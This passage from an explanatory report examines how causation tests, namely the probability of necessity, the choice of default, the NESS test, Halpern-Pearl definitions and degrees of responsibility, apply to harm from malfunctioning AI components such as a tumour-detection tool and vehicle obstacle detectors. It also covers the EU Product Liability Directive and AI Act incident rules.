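### The probability of necessity

Nobody can know for certain what a radiologist would have seen unaided, so an investigator usually has to settle for a probability. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a measure called the *probability of necessity*. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without some event X, given that both X and the outcome did occur. A value of 1 means that the harm could not have happened without X, and 0 means that it would have happened anyway. Under two assumptions, one can calculate it from two risks:

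$$\text{probability of necessity} = \frac{\text{risk with X} - \text{risk without X}}{\text{risk with X}}$$

In the invented figures, a patient whose cancer the tool misses has a 40% risk of harm. With a working tool the risk would have been zero, so the probability of necessity for the miss is (0.40 − 0) / 0.40 = 1. With no tool the risk would have been 10%, which gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75.

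The tool missed cancers in 50 patients. The 0.75 comes from sorting these patients by what the radiologist did and what the radiologist would have done without the tool.

| | Missed after the false all-clear | Caught despite the false all-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have missed unaided | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Would have caught unaided | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Twenty patients came to harm, and 15 of them would have been fine without the tool.

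The totals in the right-hand column depend on the 10% miss rate applying to the cancers this tool misses, which may be harder to detect than average. If unaided radiologists would miss 20% of these cancers, the probability of necessity compared with no tool falls to 0.5, and at 40% it falls to 0.

The zero in the table depends on a different assumption, that a false all-clear never helps anyone. A radiologist who distrusts the tool might look harder when it reports nothing. In the extreme case, the 30 patients whose tumours the radiologist caught despite the false all-clear include all 5 whose tumours an unaided radiologist would have missed. All 20 harmed patients would then have avoided harm without the tool, and the probability of necessity would be 1. If false all-clears sometimes help, the formula therefore gives only a minimum for this probability.

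Outcome data alone can't settle this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the tool. Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. In both cases 80% of patients survive, so the treatments look the same in survival data. But the mild treatment kills nobody, and half of the patients killed by the drastic one would have survived untreated.

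The probability of necessity for a death after the drastic treatment is therefore 0.5. The formula instead gives (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.20 = −1.5, which cannot be a probability. It fails here because the treatment saves some people and kills others.

The same thing happens if X is the hospital's use of the tool instead of a particular miss. The risk is 2% with the tool and 10% without it, so the formula gives −4. On the assumptions behind the table, the tool saves 95 patients whose cancers an unaided radiologist would have missed and harms 15 whose cancers the radiologist would have caught. Richens and colleagues prove that the overall difference always equals the benefit minus the harm, so the tool prevents 95 − 15 = 80 injuries overall even though it harms 15 patients.

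The experiments with real radiologists give very different values. In the chest X-ray pilot by Bernstein and colleagues, the minimum probability of necessity, compared with using no tool, was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on how the researchers presented the fake AI result. In the older mammography experiment, readers missed 79% of the cancers with the computer aid and 54% without it, which gives a minimum of 0.32. The maximum is 0.58, because readers without the aid caught only 46% of those cancers, and 46 is 58% of 79. If a court required a probability above 50%, the X-ray pilot would point clearly to but-for causation, but the mammography experiment would not settle the question even if its figures were exact.

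A threshold of 50% also treats all the harmed patients alike when nothing else distinguishes them. With a probability of 0.75, all 20 would succeed on causation, including the 5 to whom the tool made no difference. If unaided radiologists would miss a quarter of such cancers, the probability would be 0.375 and all 20 would fail, though seven or eight of them would have been fine without the tool. A tool that slightly raises many people's risk can therefore count as having caused none of the resulting harm.

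### Choosing a default

Formal definitions of harm also need a baseline, usually called a default. Richens and colleagues compare what someone did with a default action or policy. They suggest a placebo as the default for a medicine, and a standard clinical policy for a negligent medical decision. Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility*, which is a level of well-being. Roughly, they count an event as harming people if it causes them to end up below that level.

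Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute much like the tumour case. An AI system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than humans but overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. Suppose the family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital can still argue that using the system is the best policy, and that the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default, and they regard it as a feature of their definition that it allows such disagreement.

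This is useful because the parties can at least see what they disagree about, but it doesn't help a judge who has to choose. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom they quote, thinks the whole notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. Regulators can't take that advice while the statutes they apply use the word "harm".

If the comparison is with a working tool, every miss counts against the tool, however good it is. The maker could complain that its product "caused" 20 injuries by this standard while a company that sold nothing caused none, even though patients without the tool were five times as likely to be harmed. This is a reasonable objection to banning the tool, and perhaps to making the maker pay for every miss, but a weak one to the causal finding, because a particular miss can cause an injury even if the tool prevents many others.

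The problem with comparing to no tool is clearest for protective devices. Someone who sleeps through a fire because the smoke alarm stayed silent may be no worse off than someone who never had an alarm. By this comparison, a broken alarm causes harm only if the owner relied on it, for example by not buying another. The tool's misses would likewise count only for the 15 patients whose radiologist would have done better without it. The meaning of "no tool" is also becoming less clear in practice, since a hospital without this product might have bought a competitor's or paid for a second human reader.

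Another example from Beckers and colleagues gives a different reason not to use doing nothing as the default comparison. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would get 10 seconds to take over after an alert, which is longer than the time left, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him and injures him. His injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing, so by that comparison the car helped him. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. The car's maker would prefer the comparison with doing nothing, though nobody would design a car to do nothing when it is about to crash.

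Using standard practice as the baseline avoids comparison with a perfect tool or a world without the technology, but it lets whoever sets the practice set the baseline. If a hospital's policy is to use the tool, and the tool's usual misses are part of that policy, no such miss can leave a patient below the baseline. And if most hospitals adopt tools that miss the same faint tumours, patients with those tumours stop counting as harmed, even though nobody has become better at finding them.

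A working tool seems the right comparison for deciding whether a *malfunction* caused harm, because removing the malfunction leaves a component that does what it was meant to do. Comparing with no tool helps with other decisions, such as whether a hospital should have bought the product. The comparison with a working tool still has to be specified carefully. The probability of necessity of 1 depends on the invented assumption that the radiologist always acts on a correct flag. If they ignored one correct flag in twenty, the risk with a working tool would be 5% and the probability of necessity would be 0.875.

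### Proving the link

Part of the counterfactual is unusually easy to test when the component is software. Engineers can often run the same scan through the tool again, or through a corrected version, and see what it would have reported. They cannot test how the radiologist would have responded to a different report in the same way, because the radiologist now knows what happened to the patient.

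Such tests require the tool and its records to survive. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's examples include updating software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. AFME objects that responding to an incident generally involves updates and similar changes, and suggests forbidding only those that may "significantly" affect the investigation. The objection is understandable, since a provider should fix a dangerous fault quickly, but keeping a copy of the old version would often let it do so without losing the evidence.

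An injured patient has much less evidence, because the maker holds the test results, the training data and often the logs. The EU's main response is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which also makes sellers of AI agents liable without fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product.

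Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the link in two cases. The first is when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The second is when the claimant shows that the link is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, even after the maker has disclosed evidence. The maker can rebut either presumption.

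In their recitals, the European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a kind of technical complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or how its characteristics make the causal link harder to establish. The recitals also note that national standards of proof often require a high degree of probability. A probability of necessity of 0.75 might not meet such a standard, but it should be enough to make a link "likely".

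European courts had accepted presumptions before this. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 vaccine case in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to rely on "serious, specific and consistent" presumptions of defect and causation without scientific consensus. In a 2015 case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the court allowed a device to count as defective because its product group had an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular one was faulty. That reasoning should apply easily to software, since every copy of the same version is normally identical.

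The Directive requires a link between the damage and a *defect*, which is different from a malfunction. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarms mentioned in the recitals, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A manufacturer could hardly defend a smoke alarm that stayed silent in a fire by arguing that having no alarm would have been no better. But people are probably not entitled to expect a diagnostic tool that never misses a tumour.

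The baseline for a defect may therefore be an acceptable but imperfect tool. Suppose this tool misses 5% of cancers, and a court decides that patients may expect a tool to miss no more than 3%. An acceptable tool would have missed 30 of the 1,000 cancers instead of 50. With the same radiologists, 12 patients would have come to harm instead of 20, so the probability of necessity is (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4. Eight of the 20 patients would have avoided injury without the defect, but it may be impossible to tell which eight.

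A claimant in this position would probably rely on the presumption about typical damage, since a late diagnosis is an expected result of a tool that misses too many cancers. The maker might answer that 12 of the 20 would have come to harm even with an acceptable tool. It is unclear from the Directive whether a statistic like that can rebut the presumption, so courts will have to decide.

If the defect contributed to the harm, the maker's liability to the patient stays the same under Article 13 even when an act or omission of a third party, such as the radiologist, also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a product's security flaw. National law determines whether the maker can recover part of the money from the hospital. A court may, however, reduce the compensation for fault on the patient's side, for example if the patient ignored a request to come back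 for another scan.

Article 13 does not establish that the defect was a cause of the harm. The maker could still argue that it was not, because this radiologist would have ignored a correct flag and the patient would have been harmed even with a working tool.

The Directive also leaves out some of the harms in the Commission's examples of indirect causation. It covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, and its recitals exclude purely economic loss and discrimination as grounds for a claim. The refused loan and the discarded job application are therefore not covered, and neither is a claim that a hospital used a sound tool carelessly. National law covers such claims, under each country's own rules of proof. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member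 of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Later in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

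## The NESS test and overdetermined failures

The but-for test changes one thing at a time, so it works poorly when more went wrong than the harm required. In the textbook case, two fires start separately, reach a house together and burn it down. If either fire had not occurred, the other would still have destroyed the house, so neither is a but-for cause. Two people who each carelessly started one of the fires could therefore both escape liability by pointing to the other's fire.

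Describing the harm more precisely, for example as a house burning a little faster with two fires than with one, would make each fire a but-for cause, but almost everything else would count as one too. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, give the example of a passing pedestrian whose tiny gravitational pull on a bullet slightly changes how the victim dies.

### Three detectors that miss the same pedestrian

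A vehicle has three AI obstacle detectors, one using a camera, one using radar and one using lidar (a laser scanner). To avoid emergency stops for shadows and plastic bags, the vehicle brakes only if at least two detectors report an obstacle. A pedestrian steps into the road, all three detectors miss her, and the vehicle hits her. Assume nobody on board could have braked.

If the camera had worked, the vehicle would have received one report instead of none, but it needs two, so it would still have hit her. The same goes for the radar and the lidar, so no detector's miss is a but-for cause of her injury. Describing the harm more precisely doesn't change this, because with only two misses the vehicle would have hit her at the same speed and in the same place.

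Suppose the lidar had worked and only the camera and radar had missed her. One more report would then have triggered the brakes, so each miss would have been a but-for cause. Strangely, when the lidar fails too, none of the three misses is a but-for cause. If three companies supplied the detectors, each could prove that its own product's failure made no difference.

A court could instead consider several misses together and ask what would have happened without them. If any two of the three detectors had not missed the pedestrian, the vehicle would have braked. This works well if one company is responsible for all three detectors. If the suppliers are separate, the court needs a rule for deciding which failures to group, because removing the three misses and a broken car radio would also have saved the pedestrian, even though the radio was irrelevant.

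### Wright's test

In 1985 the American tort scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test for cases of overdetermined harm. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm, even if another set would have produced the harm without it.

Wright drew on the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who developed a very similar test in 1959, and on the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Mackie described a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or "INUS" condition. For example, a short circuit can be a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough to burn down a house, though it is not enough by itself. Fumerton and Kress explain that Wright's version covers overdetermined harm, which Mackie's excludes.

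Applied to the detectors, the test has four steps.

1. List the actual conditions. These include the pedestrian's position, the vehicle's speed, the two-report rule and the three misses.
2. Find a set that guarantees the collision. The background conditions plus the camera's miss and the radar's miss are enough, because only the lidar is left to report and one report won't trigger the brakes.
3. Remove the camera's miss from the set. The remaining conditions no longer guarantee a collision, because the camera and the lidar might both have reported.
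4. Conclude that the camera's miss was necessary to the set, and therefore a cause.

The same set shows that the radar's miss was a cause, and a set containing the lidar's miss and either of the others shows that the lidar's miss was also a cause. Any two misses are sufficient, and each miss is necessary for its pair to be sufficient. Engineers would call each pair a minimal cut set.

The test needs only one suitable set, so at step 2 an investigator may leave out the lidar's miss without assuming that the lidar worked. Putting all three misses into the set is an easy mistake. None of them is then necessary, because the other two are always enough.

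Some critics think this is artificial. West's *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* discusses a case, based on an American lawsuit, in which 26 equal discharges of pollution into a river kill some cattle and 18 would have been enough. To show that one discharge was a cause, a court combines it with any 17 others and ignores the remaining eight. The legal scholar David Fischer objects to ignoring those eight. West replies that the two-fires case requires the same step on a smaller scale. This seems right, because showing that each fire was a cause requires ignoring the other.

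The NESS test is harder to apply when components contribute unequally. Suppose the vehicle adds up confidence scores instead of counting reports. The camera can score 0 or 1, the lidar can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the vehicle brakes if the total reaches 2. If both score 0, the lidar's score is enough to prevent braking, because the camera can add at most 1. If the sufficient set has to contain the lidar's exact score, the camera's failure is redundant. But the set could instead contain the weaker fact that the lidar scored *no more than 1*. The camera's 0 is then necessary, because a camera score of 1 could have brought the total to 2.

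Wright accepts this kind of splitting. West reports that Wright would divide a discharge of 20 units into parts so that a 1-unit discharge can complete a set of 18. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) applies NESS without splitting to a case where Jane gives a man half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Jane is then not a cause, but she becomes one if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. Dyrkolbotn finds it odd that Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. Splitting avoids this because a full dose contains half a dose, whatever else Julie could have done. But it also makes very small contributions count as causes, so a court has to exclude trivial ones on other grounds.

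### Duplicate causes and preempted ones

The two fires are *duplicate* causes, because both reached the house and burned it. If the first fire had destroyed the house an hour before the second arrived, the first would have *preempted* the second, and the second would not be a cause. The but-for test fails in both situations, but a good test has to distinguish them.

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples in which two automated agents each run a factory whose waste alone is enough to make a village's water untreatable. If they start production at the same moment, both are causes of the water loss. If one starts a few hours earlier, the village has already lost its water when the second factory's waste arrives, so only the first is a cause.

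In Wright's example, a woman drinks poisoned tea, but someone else shoots her dead before the poison works. He argues that the poison can be part of a sufficient set only if the set includes the condition that she was alive when the poison took effect. She wasn't, so no such set of *actual* conditions exists.

This argument depends on what "sufficient" means. Fumerton and Kress distinguish two senses:

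- *Lawful sufficiency* means that the conditions, together with the laws of nature, guarantee the outcome. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun guarantee the pole's height in this sense, though a shadow obviously doesn't make a pole tall.
- *Causal sufficiency* means that the conditions bring the outcome about, which runs in one direction only, from pole to shadow.

They show why the difference matters with a ship that cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed into the river. A second bridge has also collapsed farther upstream. Wright counts only the first collapse as a cause of the delay, since the ship never got to the second. But the second collapse blocked the only route, so it too guaranteed that the ship would not arrive. If lawful sufficiency is enough, both collapses pass the NESS test, and so does the poison in the tea.

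Wright later made clear that he means causal sufficiency. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes Wright's 2011 account, in which a set is sufficient when it meets all the conditions of a causal law whose result is the harm. The second bridge then no longer counts as a cause, because it never acted on the ship.

### Brakes that nobody pressed

Preemption is much harder to identify when the possible causes are failures to act. In *Saunders System v. Adams*, a 1928 Alabama case, a company had rented out a car with defective brakes, and the driver had an accident without pressing the brake pedal. Pressing the pedal would not have prevented the accident, because the brakes didn't work, and repairing the brakes would not have prevented it, because the driver didn't press the pedal. Neither failure is therefore a but-for cause.

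In the tumour case, either the tool or the radiologist alone could have prevented the harm, so each miss was a but-for cause. The car would have stopped only if the company and the driver had both done their part, so neither failure was a but-for cause.

According to West, Wright holds that the driver's failure preempted the company's. Wright argues that a missing safeguard becomes an actual condition of an accident only if someone tries to use it, and nobody pressed the brake pedal. Fischer replies that the argument works just as well in reverse, since failing to press the pedal can have an effect only if the brakes work. West sides with Fischer and concludes that both failures pass the test. Wright also argues that the driver's failure had causal priority, but West rejects this argument as circular.

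Wright's view is somewhat plausible because braking happens in sequence. The foot moves the pedal and the pedal works the brakes, and here the driver never pressed the pedal. But both candidate causes are things that didn't happen, and it is unclear how one absence can preempt another.

The same structure can arise with an AI alarm. Suppose an AI system should sound an alarm when a hospital patient deteriorates, but it malfunctions and stays silent, and the patient suffers a brain injury. The nurse on duty had heard so many false alarms that they would have ignored a real one. The patient would have been safe only if both the alarm had sounded and the nurse had responded, so neither the silence nor the nurse's tendency to ignore alarms is a but-for cause of the injury.

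Wright and his critics argued about brakes and bridges, so applying their views to an alarm extends them. In the alarm case, Wright's two reasons lead to different results. One reason, the order of operation, makes the silent alarm the cause, because the alarm comes first, like the driver's foot, and the nurse's habit never came into play, like the worn brakes. Under his other reason, the alarm's failure should not count, because the alarm is a safeguard that nobody would have used.

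British precedent favours the maker. West describes a 1962 case, *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol*, in which a steel erector fell to his death after his employer failed to provide a safety belt. He would not have worn one, so the employer's failure was not a but-for cause of his death.

The maker's position is weaker here because, while the driver in the Alabama case did fail to press the pedal, the nurse never ignored this alarm, which didn't sound. NESS uses actual conditions, and "would have ignored it" is a prediction. One could answer that the nurse's habit of ignoring alarms was as real as the worn brakes, which are also defective only in the sense that they would fail if pressed. That reply is fair if there is good evidence of the habit, such as a switched-off pager or a log of ignored alarms. Otherwise the maker is asking a court to rely on a guess about what the nurse would have done.

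The alarm's silence is probably best treated as a factual cause, since the patient came to harm by deteriorating without anyone being alerted. What the nurse would have done can still affect compensation, which depends on how much better off the patient would have been with a working alarm.

### Formal versions

Several researchers have restated NESS using causal models, which are sets of variables and equations that can also express the but-for test. The main competing definition of causation is the one that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001.

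Halpern and Pearl extend the but-for test. Roughly, an event is a cause if the harm would have depended on it under some permitted change to the other facts. Under the older versions of their definition, an investigator may suppose that the radar had reported the pedestrian. The harm then depends on the camera's miss, so that miss is a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Halpern's stricter 2015 version, under which an investigator may only hold other facts fixed at their actual values. The radar did miss the pedestrian, so the camera's miss alone no longer qualifies. The two misses together do, because the vehicle would have braked if neither had occurred, and each is therefore part of a cause.

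In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) traces the problem with NESS to Wright's failure to define "sufficient" precisely. His *causal NESS test* requires a set of conditions to be "strongly sufficient", meaning that it still guarantees the harm after any other true facts are added. Poisoned tea guarantees a woman's death, at least in a simple model. But adding the fact that she did not die at the time the poison would have killed her removes the guarantee, because the model now allows her to have survived. The poison is therefore not a cause. This works only if the model has a variable for whether she died of the poison at that time.

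Beckers stays closer to Wright and defines causes through chains of direct causes. A condition is a *direct* NESS cause if it is a necessary element of a set that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. It is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes leads from it to the outcome. In an example philosophers use for preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock smashes it just before Billy's would have hit it. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause of the smash because it leads to a hit, which leads to the smash. Billy's throw never leads to a hit, so no such chain connects it to the smash.

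Chains of NESS causes can also include events we would not want to call causes. Suppose a vehicle's main planner would have steered into a barrier, but it freezes, and a backup takes over and steers into the same barrier. The freeze triggered the backup, which caused the collision, so the freeze is a NESS cause even though a working planner would have steered into the barrier too. Beckers's *Counterfactual NESS* definition excludes such cases by requiring, roughly, that the event have no alternative that would have led to the same harm along the same route or part of it. In a model with a variable for whether the main planner steers into the barrier, that variable lies on both routes, so the freeze is not a cause. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) recommends this definition for judging what AI systems are responsible for.

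The backup's steering is a cause on any sensible view, because without it the frozen vehicle would have missed the barrier. But if the collision happens in every situation the model allows, no event is necessary to guarantee it, so nothing counts as a cause under Halpern's causal NESS test. Beckers gives an equivalent example, in which a supervisor shoots if a trainee assassin doesn't, and takes it as proof that Halpern's test does not capture what Wright meant.

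NESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition also give different results for faults in components that were not in use. Suppose a security robot has a day sensor and a night sensor, neither of which can detect glass doors, and it walks through one during the day. The night sensor was off, so its fault was not part of any sufficient set of actual conditions and is not a cause under NESS. Beckers shows, with an abstract example of the same form, that most definitions in the Halpern-Pearl family would count it as a cause. They let one suppose that the robot was in night mode, where the night sensor's fault decides the outcome. NESS gives the better result here for investigating accidents.

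The table applies the definitions to the detectors and the Alabama car. For the car, it uses the model from *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026), in which "the brakes fail" is a separate event that happens only if someone presses the pedal.

| Definition | One detector's miss | Driver not pressing the pedal | Defective brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
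| NESS with lawful sufficiency | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern's causal NESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Beckers's Counterfactual NESS | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Only part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The last column agrees with Wright largely because of how the model is built. In a mirror-image model, the separate event would be "the driver's inaction wastes working brakes", which happens only if the brakes work. Under the same definitions, the defective brakes would then count as the cause and the driver's inaction would not. The mathematics therefore doesn't resolve Fischer's objection. A person has to decide which model describes the car better, and the order of operation is a reason to choose the one in the table.

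### Degrees of responsibility

NESS gives a yes-or-no answer, so a detector that was one of three failures counts just as much as one that failed alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other things one has to change before the harm depends on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, and the degree is 1/6.

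One other detector has to work before the camera becomes decisive, so *k* is 1 and the degree for the camera's miss is 1/2. The same holds for the radar and the lidar. The degree depends on the braking rule, even if all three detectors miss the pedestrian every time.

| The vehicle brakes if | Misses that suffice for a collision | Is each miss a but-for cause? | Degree for each miss |
|---|---|---|---|
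| At least one detector reports | All three | Yes | 1 |
| At least two report | Any two | No | 1/2 |
| All three report | Any one | No | 1/3 |

These degrees are not shares of the blame, because they add up to 3/2 under the two-report rule and 3 under the one-report rule, rather than to 1. A court that wanted to divide compensation would have to use another method or at least rescale them.

A component's degree of responsibility falls when more components fail. If only the camera and radar miss the pedestrian, each has a degree of 1. If the lidar fails too, each drops to 1/2, even though the camera's supplier did nothing better. The number is useful to an engineer who wants to know how close a component came to being decisive, but it would be a poor measure of how much blame the supplier deserves.

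Chockler and Halpern distinguish *blame* from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected given what they knew. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Objections and replies

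Fumerton and Kress accuse Wright of circularity. If his explanation of causation relies on causal sufficiency, he comes close to defining causation in terms of itself. Wright answered, in a passage West quotes, that experiments can establish the direction of a causal law. For example, they can show that changing a flagpole changes its shadow but not the reverse. The legal scholar Sandy Steel responded that anyone who designs such an experiment already has some idea of what causes what.

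The circularity objection is philosophically strong, but it matters less in an accident investigation, because engineers usually know which components send signals to which. Pearl's equations take the causal mechanisms as given, and Beckers reads them as Wright's causal laws. The remaining task, finding out which *events* were causes on a particular day, is not circular.

Another worry is that NESS counts too many things as causes, especially failures to act. Fumerton and Kress imagine a railway switchman who forgets to pull a switch, so that two trains collide. Bill Gates could have been watching the switchman but wasn't, so his absence is also a necessary element of a sufficient set. They don't think this defeats the test, since the law considers only wrongful conduct and then applies the doctrines of proximate cause. Restricting the candidates to malfunctions has a similar effect for AI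 components, since a fourth detector that nobody installed can't malfunction.

Halpern prefers to build the restriction into the definition. In his example, a hospital has 100 doctors. The one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, and the other 99 don't treat him either. Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and compares the actual one only with those at least as normal. Doctors normally treat their own patients and not each other's, so only the assigned doctor is a cause.

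This matches how people talk, but the result depends on what "normal" means. Suppose a detector misses nearly every pedestrian at night. If "normal" means *usual*, a night on which it works is less normal than one on which it fails, so the detector's unreliability keeps its miss from counting as a cause. To avoid that result, "normal" would have to mean what the detector is *supposed* to do, and then a finding of factual cause would depend on a standard that someone has set.

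The choice of model can also change the answer in other ways. Chockler and Halpern show that if a model records only who threw a rock and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are both causes. If the model also records whose rock hit, only Suzy is. And if all three detectors run the same faulty software, that fault is an ordinary but-for cause of the collision in a model that represents it with one variable, though no single detector's miss is. Halpern accepts that many disagreements about causes are disagreements about models, but says that the formalism at least makes the differences explicit. That is useful when each supplier has an interest in choosing a model that favors it.

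The NESS test also has difficulty with chance, because if a set of conditions must guarantee the harm, nothing that works by chance can be a cause. Fumerton and Kress describe a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive atom, which may take five minutes or two thousand years. If the bomb goes off after five minutes, the person who planted it clearly caused the damage, but no set of conditions guaranteed it. Adding the but-for test as an alternative solves this case, but it doesn't help if a neighbour has also planted a perfectly reliable bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

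Formal work partly repairs the NESS test for cases involving chance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) describes how VanderWeele and Robins attach to each sufficient set a random variable that indicates whether the set was actually sufficient on a given occasion. Beckers extended NESS-style definitions to models with chance in 2025. An investigator may still be unable to find out the variable's value, and often will be when it represents whether a tired nurse would have reacted.

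Researchers have not agreed on which of these definitions is best. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has been hard to find and that some researchers now argue for using several definitions.

### What courts have accepted

Courts and law reformers have accepted the results of NESS more readily than the test itself. The American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, keeps but-for as the general rule. It adds that if several acts would each have been a but-for cause at the same time in the absence of the others, each is a factual cause, which covers the two fires. Its commentary extends this to three people who independently lean on a parked car and push it off a mountain. As with the three detectors, no one's force was enough, but any two together would have been, and the Restatement treats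 all three as causes.

The Principles of European Tort Law, a model text that scholars published in 2005, also start from the but-for test. They make an exception when several activities would each *alone* have caused the damage at the same time. This wording fits the two fires but not the detectors, since one miss alone would not have caused the collision.

In *FCA v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided whether insurance policies covered businesses that closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies paid only for the effects of disease within a certain distance of the business. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the local cases. The court rejected this use of the but-for test and treated each case as an equally effective cause of the restrictions. It compared the cases to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen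 or fourteen would have been enough. The reasoning is very close to NESS, but the court was interpreting insurance contracts and did not adopt a new test for tort law.

West, who wrote before that decision, found that American courts did not appear to use NESS and that Wright had cited no court that expressly applied it. British courts had instead dealt with hard cases through exceptions to the but-for test. In *Wardlaw*, for example, a worker inhaled silica dust from several sources, only some of them due to his employer's breach of duty. The House of Lords asked whether the dust due to the breach had made a "material contribution" to his disease. West finds this phrase so vague that judges can apply it by intuition, and thinks Scottish courts should consider replacing the but-for test and its exceptions with NESS.

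The difference also matters for AI regulation, because the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents contains only a but-for test. If three suppliers' detectors fell under those reporting rules as separate systems, each supplier could read the draft literally and conclude that its malfunction had not caused the harm. The final guidance could prevent this with a sentence on combined failures.

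### Software that applies the definitions

Liepiņa and colleagues built a program that checks who or what caused the harm in a legal case under six formal definitions of causation, three of them versions of NESS. A user writes the case as a set of equations and asks whether a given fact was a cause. No definition gave the intuitively right answer in all six test cases. For the Alabama car, the plain version of NESS wrongly counted the defective brakes as a cause, while a "stepwise" version, which requires a chain of causes, identified only the driver. Most queries took less than three seconds on an ordinary laptop, and the slowest took about ten.

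One of the six is *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, a British case about a man who developed cancer after exposure to asbestos at several jobs. Liepiņa and colleagues model it with three employers, where exposure at any two was enough. Their model has the same structure as the detector case, and only the NESS versions count each employer as a cause.

The model assumes too much about the real case, however. West explains that the House of Lords could not tell how asbestos had caused the cancer and could not rule out that a single fibre had done it. The court held the employers liable because each had increased the risk. NESS can't settle such a case, because nobody knows which sets of exposures were sufficient. The program computes correctly from its equations, but those equations already assume which sets were sufficient.

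Investigators of AI systems may be better placed, because they can sometimes run the system again. *AUDITA* describes software for groups of AI agents and robots that records every command in a tamper-evident log. After an accident, the software first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which removes preempted causes. It then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the rest, and replays the events without each suspected cause to check that the risk of harm falls. If two commands were each sufficient for the outcome, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

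Its developers, Du and Chen, prove that this procedure agrees with NESS in "monotone" cases, where an extra failure can never prevent the harm. The three detectors are a monotone case, but the backup planner is not, because a failure of the main planner prevents one collision and leads to another. The exact replays also require components that behave identically every time and a log of everything that influenced the outcome, and neither condition holds for a nurse who has stopped listening to alarms.

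## From single accidents to kinds of component

An investigator applies NESS to the actual conditions of an accident, which don't exist beforehand. Anyone who classifies the tumour-detection tool in advance therefore has to choose which situations to consider and which other failures to assume alongside the tool's own.

Whether a component's malfunction counts as causing harm can depend on the safeguards around it. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI tool to read scans, and it misses a disease. If two radiologists read every scan after the tool, the patient goes untreated only if both repeat the miss. If nobody checks the scans that the tool reports as normal, the tool's miss is enough by itself. In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission wants assessors to evaluate a safety component as part of the product's overall safety assessment. That would at least lead them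 to consider the product's other parts, but the Commission doesn't explain whether to assume that those parts work.

### One failure at a time

The simplest procedure is a single-fault test. The assessor supposes that one component fails while everything else works, and checks whether anyone would get hurt. This applies the but-for test to a possible future failure, under the most favourable background conditions.

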